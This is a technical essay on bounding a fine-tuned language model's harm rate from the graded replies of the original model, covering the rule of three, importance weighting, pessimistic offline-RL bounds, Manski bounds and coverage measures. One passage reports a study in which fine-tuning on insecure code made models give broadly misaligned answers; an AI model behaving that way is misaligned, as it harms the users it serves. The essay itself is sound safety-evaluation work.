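# Bounding a fine-tuned model's harm rate from logged data by assuming the worst about unlogged behaviour

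## Logged replies, harm rates and pessimistic estimates

Before releasing a language model, developers send it prompts, collect the replies and have people or other models grade them for harm. This produces a log, a fixed set of prompts, replies and harm grades from one model. Developers then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, so the model they release differs from the one that produced the log. Grading takes time and money, so developers would like to use the old log as evidence about the new model. One possible method comes from offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn to make decisions from past records alone. Its usual rule where records are sparse is pessimism, which means assuming the worst value consistent with the data. It is unclear whether this rule gives limits on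 harm that are tight enough for a developer to use.

Suppose model A has answered 100,000 prompts once each, and graders found none of the replies harmful. The developer then fine-tunes A into model B, and nobody has graded any of B's replies. What is the most harm B could do per reply?

### What a clean log establishes about model A

Let x be a prompt and y a reply, and let h(x, y) be 1 if the grader counts the reply as harmful under a stated standard and 0 if not. A model π gives every possible reply to x some probability. Its harm rate is the average grade over prompts from a stated distribution and over the model's own replies to them:

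H(π) = E[h(x, y)], with x from the prompt distribution and y from π(· | x).

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, defines the same average for any bounded measure of misbehaviour and contrasts it with the average over a fixed collection of replies from another source. The two averages can differ whenever the model's own replies differ from those in the collection. H(A) and H(B) use the same prompts and grader, so any difference between them comes from the replies.

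The definition of a harm rate includes the grader. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use an automatic judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and call a reply harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 could raise every harm rate in their study without any change in the models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues more generally that a measured rate describes the model together with the prompting method, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling plan.

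The log has no harmful replies out of 100,000, so the point estimate of H(A), the best single guess from the log, is zero. A may still sometimes do harm, and a 95% upper confidence bound allows for this. The bound comes from a procedure whose output is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. If A's true harm rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance that n replies are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound for a log with no harmful replies, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

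Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of zero complications in samples of more than 30 patients. For A the bound is 3/100,000, or 0.003%, so a service that sends a million replies a day could still send 30 harmful ones. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. By Kaur's figures, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful replies bounds the rate at about 0.57%.

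The rule needs independent draws from the distribution in question, and some published zeros do not come from such draws. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several from developers' reports. An OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic figure counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these counts can be used directly as n. How the replies are sampled also matters. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request at random, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The 74.0%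 is not a harm rate, since one harmful reply in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, but a log of greedy replies would have missed nearly all of this behaviour. In the running example, A's replies therefore have to be random samples under the settings that users will meet.

The 0.003% still covers only A, because each factor (1 − p) in the calculation is the probability of a clean reply from A. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, and not always as the developer intends. Training on ordinary instruction data without any harmful examples can make a model comply with harmful requests more often. Researchers have replicated this effect across families of openly available models, according to the literature review in *SafeTune* (2026). The size of the change is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned versions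 of two base models, reports different harmfulness scores for versions that differed only in the random seed.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case, in which models trained to write insecure code also showed troubling behaviour unrelated to code. According to the publisher's summary in Japanese, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a particular set of unrelated questions after the training, and to 0% before. The researchers taught the model a bad habit on purpose, so the 20% figure doesn't predict the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. But a log of the original model's answers to those questions would have shown no more harm than A's log did.

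### Reweighting A's replies to stand for B's

A's log can still carry information about B where both models give the same replies at different rates. Importance weighting uses this overlap. It multiplies each logged grade by the likelihood ratio w(x, y) = B(y | x) / A(y | x), the new model's probability of the reply divided by the logging model's. Averaged over A's replies, the weighted grades equal B's harm rate:

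H(B) = E[w(x, y) · h(x, y)], with y from A(· | x).

The identity holds because A produces the reply y with probability A(y | x), and the weight divides by that probability, leaving only B(y | x).

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions. Model A refuses 90% of the time and gives the instructions 10% of the time. Model B refuses 60% of the time and gives them 40% of the time. A refusal has weight 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, and the instructions have weight 0.4/0.1, or 4. Among 100 replies from A, about 10 contain the instructions. Each of these counts four times, so the weighted average using only A's replies is about 40/100, which is B's harm rate.

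Now suppose A always refuses and B is unchanged. The log contains 100 refusals, each with a weight of 0.6 and a grade of 0, so the estimate of B's harm rate is 0%, although the true rate is still 40%. The weight of the instructions would be 0.4/0, but no logged reply contains them, so the calculation never reaches that division and finishes without an error. The only visible sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.6 instead of 1. The missing 0.4 is B's unsupported mass, the probability that B gives a reply outside A's support, which is the set of replies A could have given. To rule this out, the logger must give positive probability to everything the new policy might do, a condition stated in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025).

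A tiny positive probability satisfies the condition but leaves the estimate unreliable. Suppose A gives the instructions once in a million replies. Each such reply then has a weight of 400,000. About 90% of logs of 100,000 replies will contain no such reply and give an estimate of 0%. Most of the others will contain exactly one and give an estimate of 400%. The average over many logs is the correct 40%, but the developer has only one log. Longer replies make this worse, because the likelihood ratio of a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. Jiang and Xie show that if the ratio at each step can reach C, the ratio after H steps can reach C to the power H. If C is 1.1 and the reply has 100 tokens, that is almost 14,000.

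In the running example, importance weighting doesn't give a useful point estimate. Every logged grade is 0, so every weighted grade is 0, and the estimate of H(B) is 0 for any B, including one trained to do harm. Distinguishing a mild B from a dangerous one requires an upper bound.

Importance weighting works on language models in more favourable conditions. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original does harm. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their altered model produces harmful replies more often than the original, and they can blend the two models to guarantee shared support. By contrast, a clean log from A consists mostly of the replies that matter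 least to the estimate. Angell and colleagues also draw fresh samples, and they produce point estimates rather than upper bounds.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, called a policy, by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. Its early mistakes do no damage in a simulator, but Jiang and Xie point to clinical trials and online education, where no accurate simulator of people exists and those mistakes would affect real patients and students. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records of how an earlier policy acted to find or evaluate a different policy. The same setup applies to language models, where the prompt is the situation, the reply is the action and the grade supplies the reward. A is the policy that produced the records, and B is the policy being evaluated.

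Rarely tried actions can look good by luck in logged data. If 700 of 1,000 patients recovered on one treatment and 2 of 2 on another, the second has the higher point estimate, 100% to 70%. The 95% lower bounds are about 67% for the first and 22% for the second, so a pessimistic method picks the first. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the general method as choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an offline learner cannot run experiments to improve its coverage, meaning how well the records represent what the new policy does, so it uses pessimism to protect against the gaps.

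To apply this to harm, we define a reply's reward as 1 − h(x, y), which is 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one. The value of B is then the share of its replies that are harmless, 1 − H(B), so a lower bound on the value gives an upper bound on harm. For example, if the value is at least 0.97, at most 3% of B's replies are harmful. A pessimistic estimate assigns replies missing from the log the worst possible reward, 0, which means counting them as harmful.

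The resulting bound can be true but uninformative. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove this in *StepCOPS* with two hypothetical worlds. In both, the old policy always takes one action and the new policy always takes another, but the new action earns the best possible reward in one world and the worst in the other. The logs from the two worlds are identical, so a method that is valid in both can guarantee only the worst reward, which it could have done without the logs. The equivalent for harm rates is a bound of 100%, which is vacuous. A bound of 2% is not vacuous, since it rules out almost every possible rate, but it can't show that a model meets a developer's release limit of 0.1%.

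Pessimistic methods can work well for learning a policy and still give bounds on harm that are too large to be useful. A learning algorithm can avoid actions with little data, and its bound needs to be tight only near the best policies. The developer has already trained B and needs a bound on B's harm rate, even if B often gives replies that are rare in the log. However, a bound for one fixed policy is easier to prove than one that must hold for every candidate policy at once. The developer loses this advantage by training twenty versions of B and using the same log to pick the one with the lowest bound. That version may have been picked by luck, so the bound has to account for all twenty.

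### Old grades, fresh replies and fresh grades

Discussions of old evaluation data often run together three situations that call for different methods.

In the strictest case, the developer has A's graded replies and no replies from B, so any estimate for B has to rest on likelihood ratios or assumptions. This can work when the choices are few. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports such an evaluation on logs from a coaching system, but it reweights the system's choices of tool and answering style, not the wording of its replies. The weights were capped at 50, and at most 0.29% of them hit the cap. Reweighting whole replies is much harder. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts, and reweighted logs put pairs of them in the right order 47% of the time, slightly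 worse than chance. They measured the quality of replies, not harm.

More commonly, the developer still has the old prompts and can have B answer them again. Anyone who can compute a likelihood ratio already has access to B's probabilities, and can usually sample from B as well. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) also relies on the fact that any model can produce a new reply to an old context. The developer then knows what B replies but lacks grades for those replies. Landesberg and Narayan regard this as the normal case for language models, because generating text is cheap and expert grading is expensive. Using fresh replies and an automatic judge calibrated on a small set of costlier grades, they ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average. Pessimistic assumptions are still useful here, but they now apply to replies that nobody has reliably graded rather than replies that A never gave.

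If the developer can both sample B and grade the replies at will, the rule of three applies to B directly and the old log is not needed. Any bound from old data can therefore be judged by how many fresh grades it would save. About 3,000 independent fresh replies from B, none of them harmful, bound its harm rate at 0.1%, and 60 bound it at 5%. A pessimistic bound of 5% from A's 100,000 replies would save the developer only 60 grades, so it would be worth the trouble only where grading is very expensive or B's replies are unavailable.

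Two searches of preprints posted since January 2025 turned up no study that computes a pessimistic harm bound for one language model from another model's graded replies. The evidence therefore has to come from adjacent work, which includes proofs about worst cases, experiments in offline reinforcement learning, and studies that use one model's rated replies to score another. The closest language-model study is by Shihab and colleagues. They take 24 configurations, each a model with its prompt and settings, and use replies to 4,000 prompts to propose a score for each configuration that at least 90% of its replies should reach. They then test the proposed scores on replies to 2,500 new prompts, correcting for the choice among 24 candidates. In 500 repeated trials, the guarantee held for the chosen configuration 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. But each configuration was scored on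 its own fresh replies rather than another model's, and a jury of language models gave the scores. Shihab and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the jury's score and not human safety.

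## The bound when every unlogged reply is counted as harmful

Model A's log contains evidence about the replies that both models give, so a pessimistic bound on model B's harm rate only has to count B's other replies as harmful. In Shihab and colleagues' two hypothetical worlds, the old and new policies had no actions in common, so the bound was 100%. A fine-tuned model usually still gives many of the original model's replies, so the bound can be lower.

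### Splitting B's harm rate in two

Let S(x) be A's support for the prompt x. Every reply from B falls either inside S(x) or outside it, so B's harm rate is the sum of two parts:

H(B) = E[h(x, y) · 1{y in S(x)}] + E[h(x, y) · 1{y not in S(x)}], with y from B(· | x).

The symbol 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term, the supported harm R, is the probability that B gives a harmful reply that A could also have given. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same split to evaluate any policy from another policy's records.

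Importance weighting can estimate R, because every reply inside the support has a finite weight. It can't reach the second term, because A never produces a reply there. All the developer knows about h outside the support is that it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 turns the second term into B's unsupported mass, u. Setting it to 0 removes the term. Together these give

R ≤ H(B) ≤ R + u.

In the earlier example, A always refused and B gave dangerous instructions 40% of the time. R is 0 and u is 40%, so B's harm rate lies between 0% and 40%. The true rate is 40%, the top of that range. If fine-tuning had instead taught B to tell a harmless joke 40% of the time, the log, R and u would be the same, but the true rate would be 0%.

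Ordinary importance weighting on harm grades returns the bottom of this range. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the method's average error is exactly minus the expected reward on unsupported actions, because it in effect gives those actions a reward of zero. Weighting the harm grade h therefore treats unlogged replies as harmless. To count them as harmful, a developer can weight 1 − h instead and subtract the result from 1, which gives the top of the range. In the refusal example, 100 refusals, each with a weight of 0.6 and a harmlessness grade of 1, give a harmless share of 60%, and therefore a harm rate of at most 40%.

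### Manski's bounds for missing outcomes

The formula comes from economics and statistics, where the usual reference is the economist Charles Manski. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) covers data in which each person receives one treatment and nobody sees how they would have fared under the other. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) gives the general result for missing outcomes, with people who decline to report their income in a survey as one example.

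Suppose 1,000 people receive such a survey, 800 answer, and 160 of those are poor. The share of poor people is 16% if none of the other 200 is poor, and 36% if all of them are. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the answers are missing. Replies inside A's support correspond to the people who answered, and replies outside it to those who did not. Manski attributed the late arrival of such a simple result partly to social scientists' fixation on single-value estimates and their belief that bounds would be uninformative.

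The result needs an outcome with a known maximum. A harm rate has one because no grade exceeds 1. Damage in money or lives has no known maximum, so the missing values could be arbitrarily large, and an unsupported mass of even 0.01% would leave B's expected damage without an upper bound.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) points out that Manski's original bounds on a treatment effect always include zero, so by themselves they can never show that a treatment works. Doctors may choose treatments for reasons that are missing from the records, in which case even the recorded outcomes can mislead about other patients. The paper assumes that the records contain all the relevant reasons, so it needs the worst case only for patients who would almost never receive one of the treatments. The range is then as wide as that group's share of the population.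 A language model's log meets this assumption by design, because A draws each reply at random given only the prompt. The log no longer meets it if someone removes replies, for example by deleting those that a safety filter blocked.

### Why no method can lower the bound without a further assumption

No estimator can guarantee a bound lower than R + u from the same logs. Two worlds could have the same prompts, the same models A and B, and the same grades for every reply inside A's support, yet differ in whether the replies outside it are harmful. If all of those replies are harmless, B's harm rate is R, and if all of them are harmful, it is R + u. A never gives a reply outside its support, so every possible log is equally likely in both worlds.

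Any method that computes a 95% upper bound from a log must return at least R + u for at least 95% of logs in the harmful world. The harmless world produces the same logs with the same probabilities, so the method also returns at least R + u for at least 95% of logs there, even though B's true rate is only R. Statisticians call a bound sharp when no valid method can usually give a lower one.

The argument doesn't depend on language models. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a version for systems that choose among several processing steps, using two sets of steps that produce identical data but have different values. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper on AI agents that choose software tools, uses a similar pair to show that both ends of the range are consistent with the data. If the new policy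 can choose a tool that the old one never tried, Li's evaluator reports the value as "not identified", meaning that the data do not determine it, instead of predicting it. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of reweighting methods, makes the more general point that a range is the correct answer here, because it reflects what the data can identify and not a weakness of the method.

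The difference between two new models' harm rates can be easier to determine than either rate. Suppose the developer trains two versions of B that give the same unlogged replies with the same probabilities. Those replies add the same amount to both harm rates, so their contribution cancels in the difference. Li tested this idea with a policy that kept the existing policy's choices where the log had no support. The change in value was identifiable in all five runs with missing support, although conservative confidence bounds still did not certify an improvement. This comparison helps the developer rank versions of B, but it can't show that any of them meets a fixed limit on harm unless one version already has a bound from other evidence.

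### The bound from A's 100,000 clean replies

The table uses the 0.003% bound on A's harm rate as the supported part of B's bound and adds each of five values of the unsupported mass in turn. It compares the totals with tolerances of one harmful reply in 100 and one in 10,000.

| B's unsupported mass | Upper bound on B's harm rate | At most 1 in 100 (1%)? | At most 1 in 10,000 (0.01%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
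| 0.01% | 0.013% | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 0.103% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 1.003% | No | No |
| 10% | 10.003% | No | No |
| 90% | 90.003% | No | No |

None of these bounds is vacuous, but most are too loose to use. The bound can meet the stricter tolerance only if at most 7 in 100,000 of B's replies fall outside A's support.

A larger log would barely change the table. With 10 million clean replies from A, the supported part would fall from 0.003% to 0.00003%. The bound in the top row would fall from 0.013% to 0.01003%, which is still above the stricter tolerance, and the bound in the bottom row would still round to 90%. Manski distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data from the same source. The unsupported mass is an identification problem, so more replies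 from A would not reduce it.

*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) gives a medical example of how large such a gap can be in ordinary records. Patients who lose a lot of weight early in a treatment and have no side effects may almost never stop treatment at six months. Such patients are common, but the records can't show what stopping then would do to them, and records of more patients from the same doctors would have the same gap. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* proposes either assuming a link between the untried actions and the tried ones or collecting new data from a policy that sometimes tries the untried actions. The developer's obvious source of such data is B.

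The 0.003% in the table is itself generous. It is a bound on A's harm rate, and it carries over to the supported part of B's only if fine-tuning did not make the harmful replies that A could already give more likely. If B gives them ten times as often, the supported part can reach 0.03%. A developer can allow for this by choosing a limit W on the likelihood ratio w and moving every reply with a higher ratio into the worst-case part. On the remaining replies, B can do at most W times as much harm as A, so

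H(B) ≤ W · H(A) + P(w > W), where P(w > W) is the probability that B gives a reply with a ratio above W.

In the earlier example where A gives dangerous instructions once in a million replies and B gives them 40% of the time, reweighting usually estimated B's harm rate as 0%. With W set to 10, all the dangerous instructions fall in the worst-case part, and a log of 100,000 harmless replies gives a bound of 40.03%.

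A higher W makes the worst-case term smaller and the other term larger. If 0.5% of B's replies have a ratio above 10 and 0.1% have a ratio above 100, then W = 10 gives a bound of 0.53% and W = 100 gives 0.4%. At W = 1,000, the other term alone is 3%. Susmann and colleagues face the same choice when they decide how rarely a type of patient must receive a treatment before the worst case applies. Their confidence intervals hold for all cut-offs at once, so a researcher may try many cut-offs and report the narrowest interval.

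### Measuring the unsupported mass without harm grades

The unsupported mass depends on which replies A and B give, not on whether those replies are harmful. The worst-case formula of Khan and colleagues therefore uses the new policy's probabilities and the situations in which it acts, but no outcomes. If there are only a few possible actions, one can add up the new policy's probabilities for the unsupported ones. A language model has far too many possible replies for that, so the developer has to estimate the sum by sampling.

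The developer draws prompts from the stated distribution, has B answer each one once, and checks whether each answer lies inside A's support. The share that falls outside estimates u. If none of m answers falls outside, the rule of three bounds u at about 3/m. Showing that u is at most 0.007%, as the stricter tolerance requires, would therefore take about 43,000 answers from B, all inside the support. Bounding B's harm rate at 0.01% directly would take fewer answers, 30,000 with none harmful, but all of them would need to be graded for harm.

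The membership test should place doubtful replies outside the support. Wrongly excluding a familiar reply only makes the bound higher than necessary, but if the test wrongly includes a new kind of reply, the bound can fall below the true harm rate. The developer also has to define the support before sampling, since for free text the choice of definition alone can move u from almost 0% to almost 100%.

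### If most unlogged replies are harmless

Suppose the developer fine-tunes A on a shop's returns policy. B now names the shop, quotes its deadlines and signs off with its slogan. A would rarely have written these replies, so u could be 90% under a narrow definition of support, and the worst-case bound would be 90.003%. A harm rate that high is implausible for answers about returns. The objection is that most unlogged replies are harmless, and that counting all of them as harmful ignores what is known about ordinary fine-tuning.

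It is a fair objection, but "most" has to become a number before it can improve the bound. Let c be a cap on the share of B's unsupported replies that are harmful. The unsupported part is then at most c · u instead of u, and the bound becomes

H(B) ≤ R + c · u.

For this to stay within a tolerance t, c can be at most (t − R)/u, the break-even cap. If R alone exceeds t, no cap is low enough. The next table gives the break-even cap for each row of the previous table, and the number of unsupported replies that graders would have to check and find harmless to establish that cap with 95% confidence. These counts come from the exact formula behind the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is small.

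| B's unsupported mass | Break-even cap for 1% | Clean grades needed | Break-even cap for 0.01% | Clean grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none needed | 0 | 70% | 3 |
| 0.1% | none needed | 0 | 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 99.7% | 1 | 0.7% | 427 |
| 10% | 9.97% | 29 | 0.07% | about 4,300 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 269 | 0.0078% | about 38,500 |

With an unsupported mass of 10% and a tolerance of 1%, it is enough for about nine in ten unlogged replies to be harmless. Under the stricter tolerance, at most 7 in 10,000 can be harmful. In the shop example, the limit would be 8 in 100,000, and general familiarity with fine-tuned models can't establish a rate that low.

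The easiest way to justify a low cap is to assume that unlogged replies are harmful no more often than logged ones. This would set c at about 0.003% and satisfy both tolerances in every row. Manski discusses the equivalent assumption for surveys, that people who do not answer resemble those who do. The data alone can neither refute nor support this assumption.

Safety training also gives a specific reason to doubt it here. In *DOLCE*, Tamano (2025) observes that gaps in logs are common because the systems that produce the logs often follow safety rules, as when clinical guidelines exclude a treatment for certain patients. Safety training similarly makes a language model's harmful replies rare on purpose. The replies that A never gives may therefore include an unusually large share of harmful ones. Fine-tuning can bring these back, and the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure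 code are an extreme case.

A developer who has graded earlier fine-tuned models could instead measure the share of each model's unsupported replies that was harmful and use the highest share as the cap. That is better evidence, but it assumes that the new training resembles the old, and even models that differ only in their random seed can receive different harmfulness scores. The developer could also assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar rates of harm. This limits how harmful an unlogged reply can be if it closely resembles logged ones. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski describes the general dilemma as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust. He adds that richer data can ease this dilemma.

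Here the richer data would be grades for some of B's unsupported replies. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) take this approach to the related problem of finding the best policy. They argue that old data alone generally can't remove the error from unsupported actions, so their method tries those actions and uses the old data for the others. A developer could likewise sample B, set aside the replies inside A's support, and send a random selection of the others to graders. With an unsupported mass of 1%, B would have to produce about 43,000 replies to supply the 427 unsupported ones in the table, but graders would see only those. Without A's log, they would have to grade about 30,000 replies to reach the same tolerance.

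How many grades the log saves depends on how much of B's behaviour it covers. At the 1% tolerance, grading B from scratch takes about 300 clean replies. The log reduces this to 29 if the unsupported mass is 10%, but only to 269 if it is 90%. At the 0.01% tolerance and an unsupported mass of 90%, using the log takes more grades than ignoring it, about 38,500 against 30,000. The supported part takes up 0.003 of the 0.01 percentage points allowed, and the remaining 0.007 is too little for so many unlogged replies. At this tolerance, A's log saves grades only if the unsupported mass is below 70%.

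These counts treat the unsupported mass as known and use a 95% bound for each of the supported part and the cap. In practice all three figures are uncertain, and if each has a 95% bound, their chances of error can add up to 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can set each bound at about 98.3% confidence, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.1. The number of clean grades required then rises from 427 to about 690, provided that 1% is now the upper bound on the unsupported mass rather than an estimate.

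## What it means for a log to cover free-text replies

B's unsupported mass depends on which replies count as supported. When there are a few fixed options, an option is supported if A could have picked it. Free text allows several reasonable definitions of support, and they lead to very different bounds.

### Counting only replies that appear in the log

Under the strictest definition, a reply is supported only if the log contains the same reply to the same prompt, word for word. Every supported reply then has a grade, so nobody has to assume that similar replies are equally harmful. But long replies almost never recur. If a reply has 50 points where A is equally likely to use either of two words, A can produce about 10¹⁵ versions of it. Nearly all of B's replies would be missing from the log, so the unsupported mass and the worst-case bound would both be close to 100%.

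This happens even without fine-tuning. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, so that A's 100,000 clean replies bound B's harm rate at 0.003%. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is new is the share of samples that have appeared exactly once. If all the logged replies differ, the estimate is 100%, and exact matching raises the bound from 0.003% to about 100%. The 0.003% bound comes from the rule of three, which needs only a random sample of A's replies and doesn't require that sample to contain every reply A might give.

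Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, sampled many answers to the same question from a small model and measured the share of tokens in openings that matched an earlier answer. For programming questions, this share rose from about 11% to about 17% as they drew more answers. These figures cover only shared openings, and the sampling rule had already removed unlikely tokens, which makes repetition more common.

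Exact matching can still work for very short outputs, such as a yes or no, a fixed refusal sentence or a choice among five tools.

### Counting every reply the logging model could give

The worst-case formula uses a looser definition, under which a reply is supported if A gives it any positive probability. A language model computes the probability of each token with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. A therefore gives some probability to every possible string, including dangerous instructions that it would produce once in a trillion replies. B's unsupported mass is then 0% however B was trained, and the bound shrinks to the supported harm R. But a clean log can't put a useful limit on R if B gives those instructions far more often than A does.

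Many systems do not sample from the full softmax distribution. Li and colleagues describe four common rules for discarding unlikely tokens at each step:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sampling keeps tokens that are at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely one.
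- ε-sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed value ε.

Each rule sets the probabilities of the tokens it excludes to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This makes it easy to check whether B's reply is in A's support. The developer runs the reply through A one token at a time and checks whether A's rule keeps each token. If the rule excludes even one token, the reply is outside A's support.

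Even a small chance of failure per token adds up over a long reply. If each of B's tokens has a 0.1% chance of failing the check, independently of the others, 39% of 500-token replies contain at least one failure. At 1% per token, the figure is 99.3%. This can happen even without fine-tuning. If a developer collects the log with top-p sampling and then serves the same model without it, most long replies could be unsupported.

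The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* says that one missing step makes the two distributions over whole sequences mutually singular, which would mean that A and B have no replies in common. That doesn't follow, because a missing token rules out only the replies that use it. In the 39% example, the other 61% of B's replies still have finite likelihood ratios, and the worst-case formula applies with an unsupported mass of 39%.

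### How token ratios multiply

A reply can be inside A's support and still be so rare that no realistic log would contain it. Suppose B gives every token of a 500-token reply 1.05 times the probability that A does, for example 42% instead of 40%. Each difference is small, but the likelihood ratio of the whole reply is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁰. Likelihood ratios average at most 1 over A's replies, so at most one in 4 × 10¹⁰ of them can have a ratio this high. The chance that a log of 100,000 replies contains even one is at most about 2.5 in a million.

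In a milder example, A's options for each token fall into two equally likely halves, and B makes one half 5% more likely and the other 5% less likely. Most replies contain tokens from both halves, so the changes partly cancel. The second moment of the ratio, which is the average of w² over A's replies, measures how unevenly the weights are spread. It is 1 for identical models and 1.0025 for one token in this example. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* shows that if the token ratios are independent, the second moment for a whole reply is the one-token value raised to the power of the reply's length. For 500 tokens that is 1.0025⁵⁰⁰, or about 3.5. *VESPO* (2026), a paper about training language models on replies from their earlier versions, gives the same exponential growth as the reason plain weighting of whole replies is impractical.

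The effective sample size turns this spread into a number of replies. For logged weights w₁ to wₙ it is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Four replies of equal weight have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to about 1.2, because the average depends almost entirely on one reply. If the log is large enough to contain the replies with the heaviest weights, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the second moment, so A's 100,000 replies would have an effective sample size of about 28,700 in the milder example.

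The effective sample size can be much smaller with real language models. Landesberg and Narayan logged replies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and computed weights for several other configurations. The effective sample size was below 1% of the log for a larger Llama model, for the same model with a different system prompt (its standing instructions), and for a deliberately unhelpful version. For an unchanged copy of the logging model, it should have been 100% but was 26%. They suspect this was due to differences in how the software split text into tokens and random variation in the provider's system. Likelihood ratios obtained through a provider can therefore be wrong even when the two models are identical.

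A common fix is to cap the large weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), another study of training on old replies, notes that this makes results steadier but introduces bias. In a harm estimate, capping the weight of a harmful reply lowers the result, so a valid upper bound has to count the replies above the cap as harmful. Another fix replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. The reply with a ratio of 4 × 10¹⁰ then gets a weight of 1.05, the same as a ten-token reply with a ratio of 1.05 at each token, whose true ratio is only 1.6. As *VESPO* points out, this correction depends on length and no longer gives the right average.

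Landesberg and Narayan also smoothed their weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the resulting rankings of models were still no better than chance. They explain this by the share of logged replies that are typical of the new model. A reply is typical if its per-token probability under the new model is above that of the least likely 10% of the model's own replies. The share was 80% for the unchanged copy, 49% for the changed system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful version and 19% for the larger model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged data when this share is below 70%.

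Low shares explain only part of the failure. In the formula for the smallest possible standard error, they increase the error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but the reported total increase is 24-fold to 61-fold. Most of that increase presumably comes from uneven weights among the typical replies. Smoothing hides this unevenness but adds no evidence about replies missing from the log.

### Measuring coverage by degree

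The simplest graded measure is C, the largest likelihood ratio of B to A over all replies. B can do at most C times as much harm as A, so the bound is C · H(A), with no worst-case term. With A's harm rate at 0.003%, the bound on B stays below 1% if C is at most 333. For a 500-token reply, that is an average ratio of about 1.012 per token. The measure is easy to interpret, but it depends entirely on the reply with the largest ratio, even if neither model would ever give that reply in practice.

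The second moment reflects how common the extreme ratios are. B's harm rate is at most the square root of the product of the second moment and H(A), which is about 1% in the example with 5% changes. Chi-square divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is the second moment minus 1.

A third measure keeps more detail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile, which here takes the form

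Cov_N(B ∥ A) = P(B(y | x) / A(y | x) ≥ N), with y from B(· | x).

The coverage profile is the share of B's replies that B gives at least N times as often as A does. A low value means that model A covers B's replies well. Chen and colleagues use the profile to study pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They show that it determines whether drawing N answers from the model and keeping the best one works well. The coverage profile is also the worst-case part of the earlier bound that limits the likelihood ratio, with N as the limit.

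The order of the two models matters. Suppose B gives one of A's usual replies half the time and a reply that A never gives the other half. B can still give every reply that A gives, only half as often, so Cov_N(A ∥ B) is 0 for every N above 2. But A never gives the other half of B's replies, so Cov_N(B ∥ A) is 50% for every N. A harm bound requires this second value.

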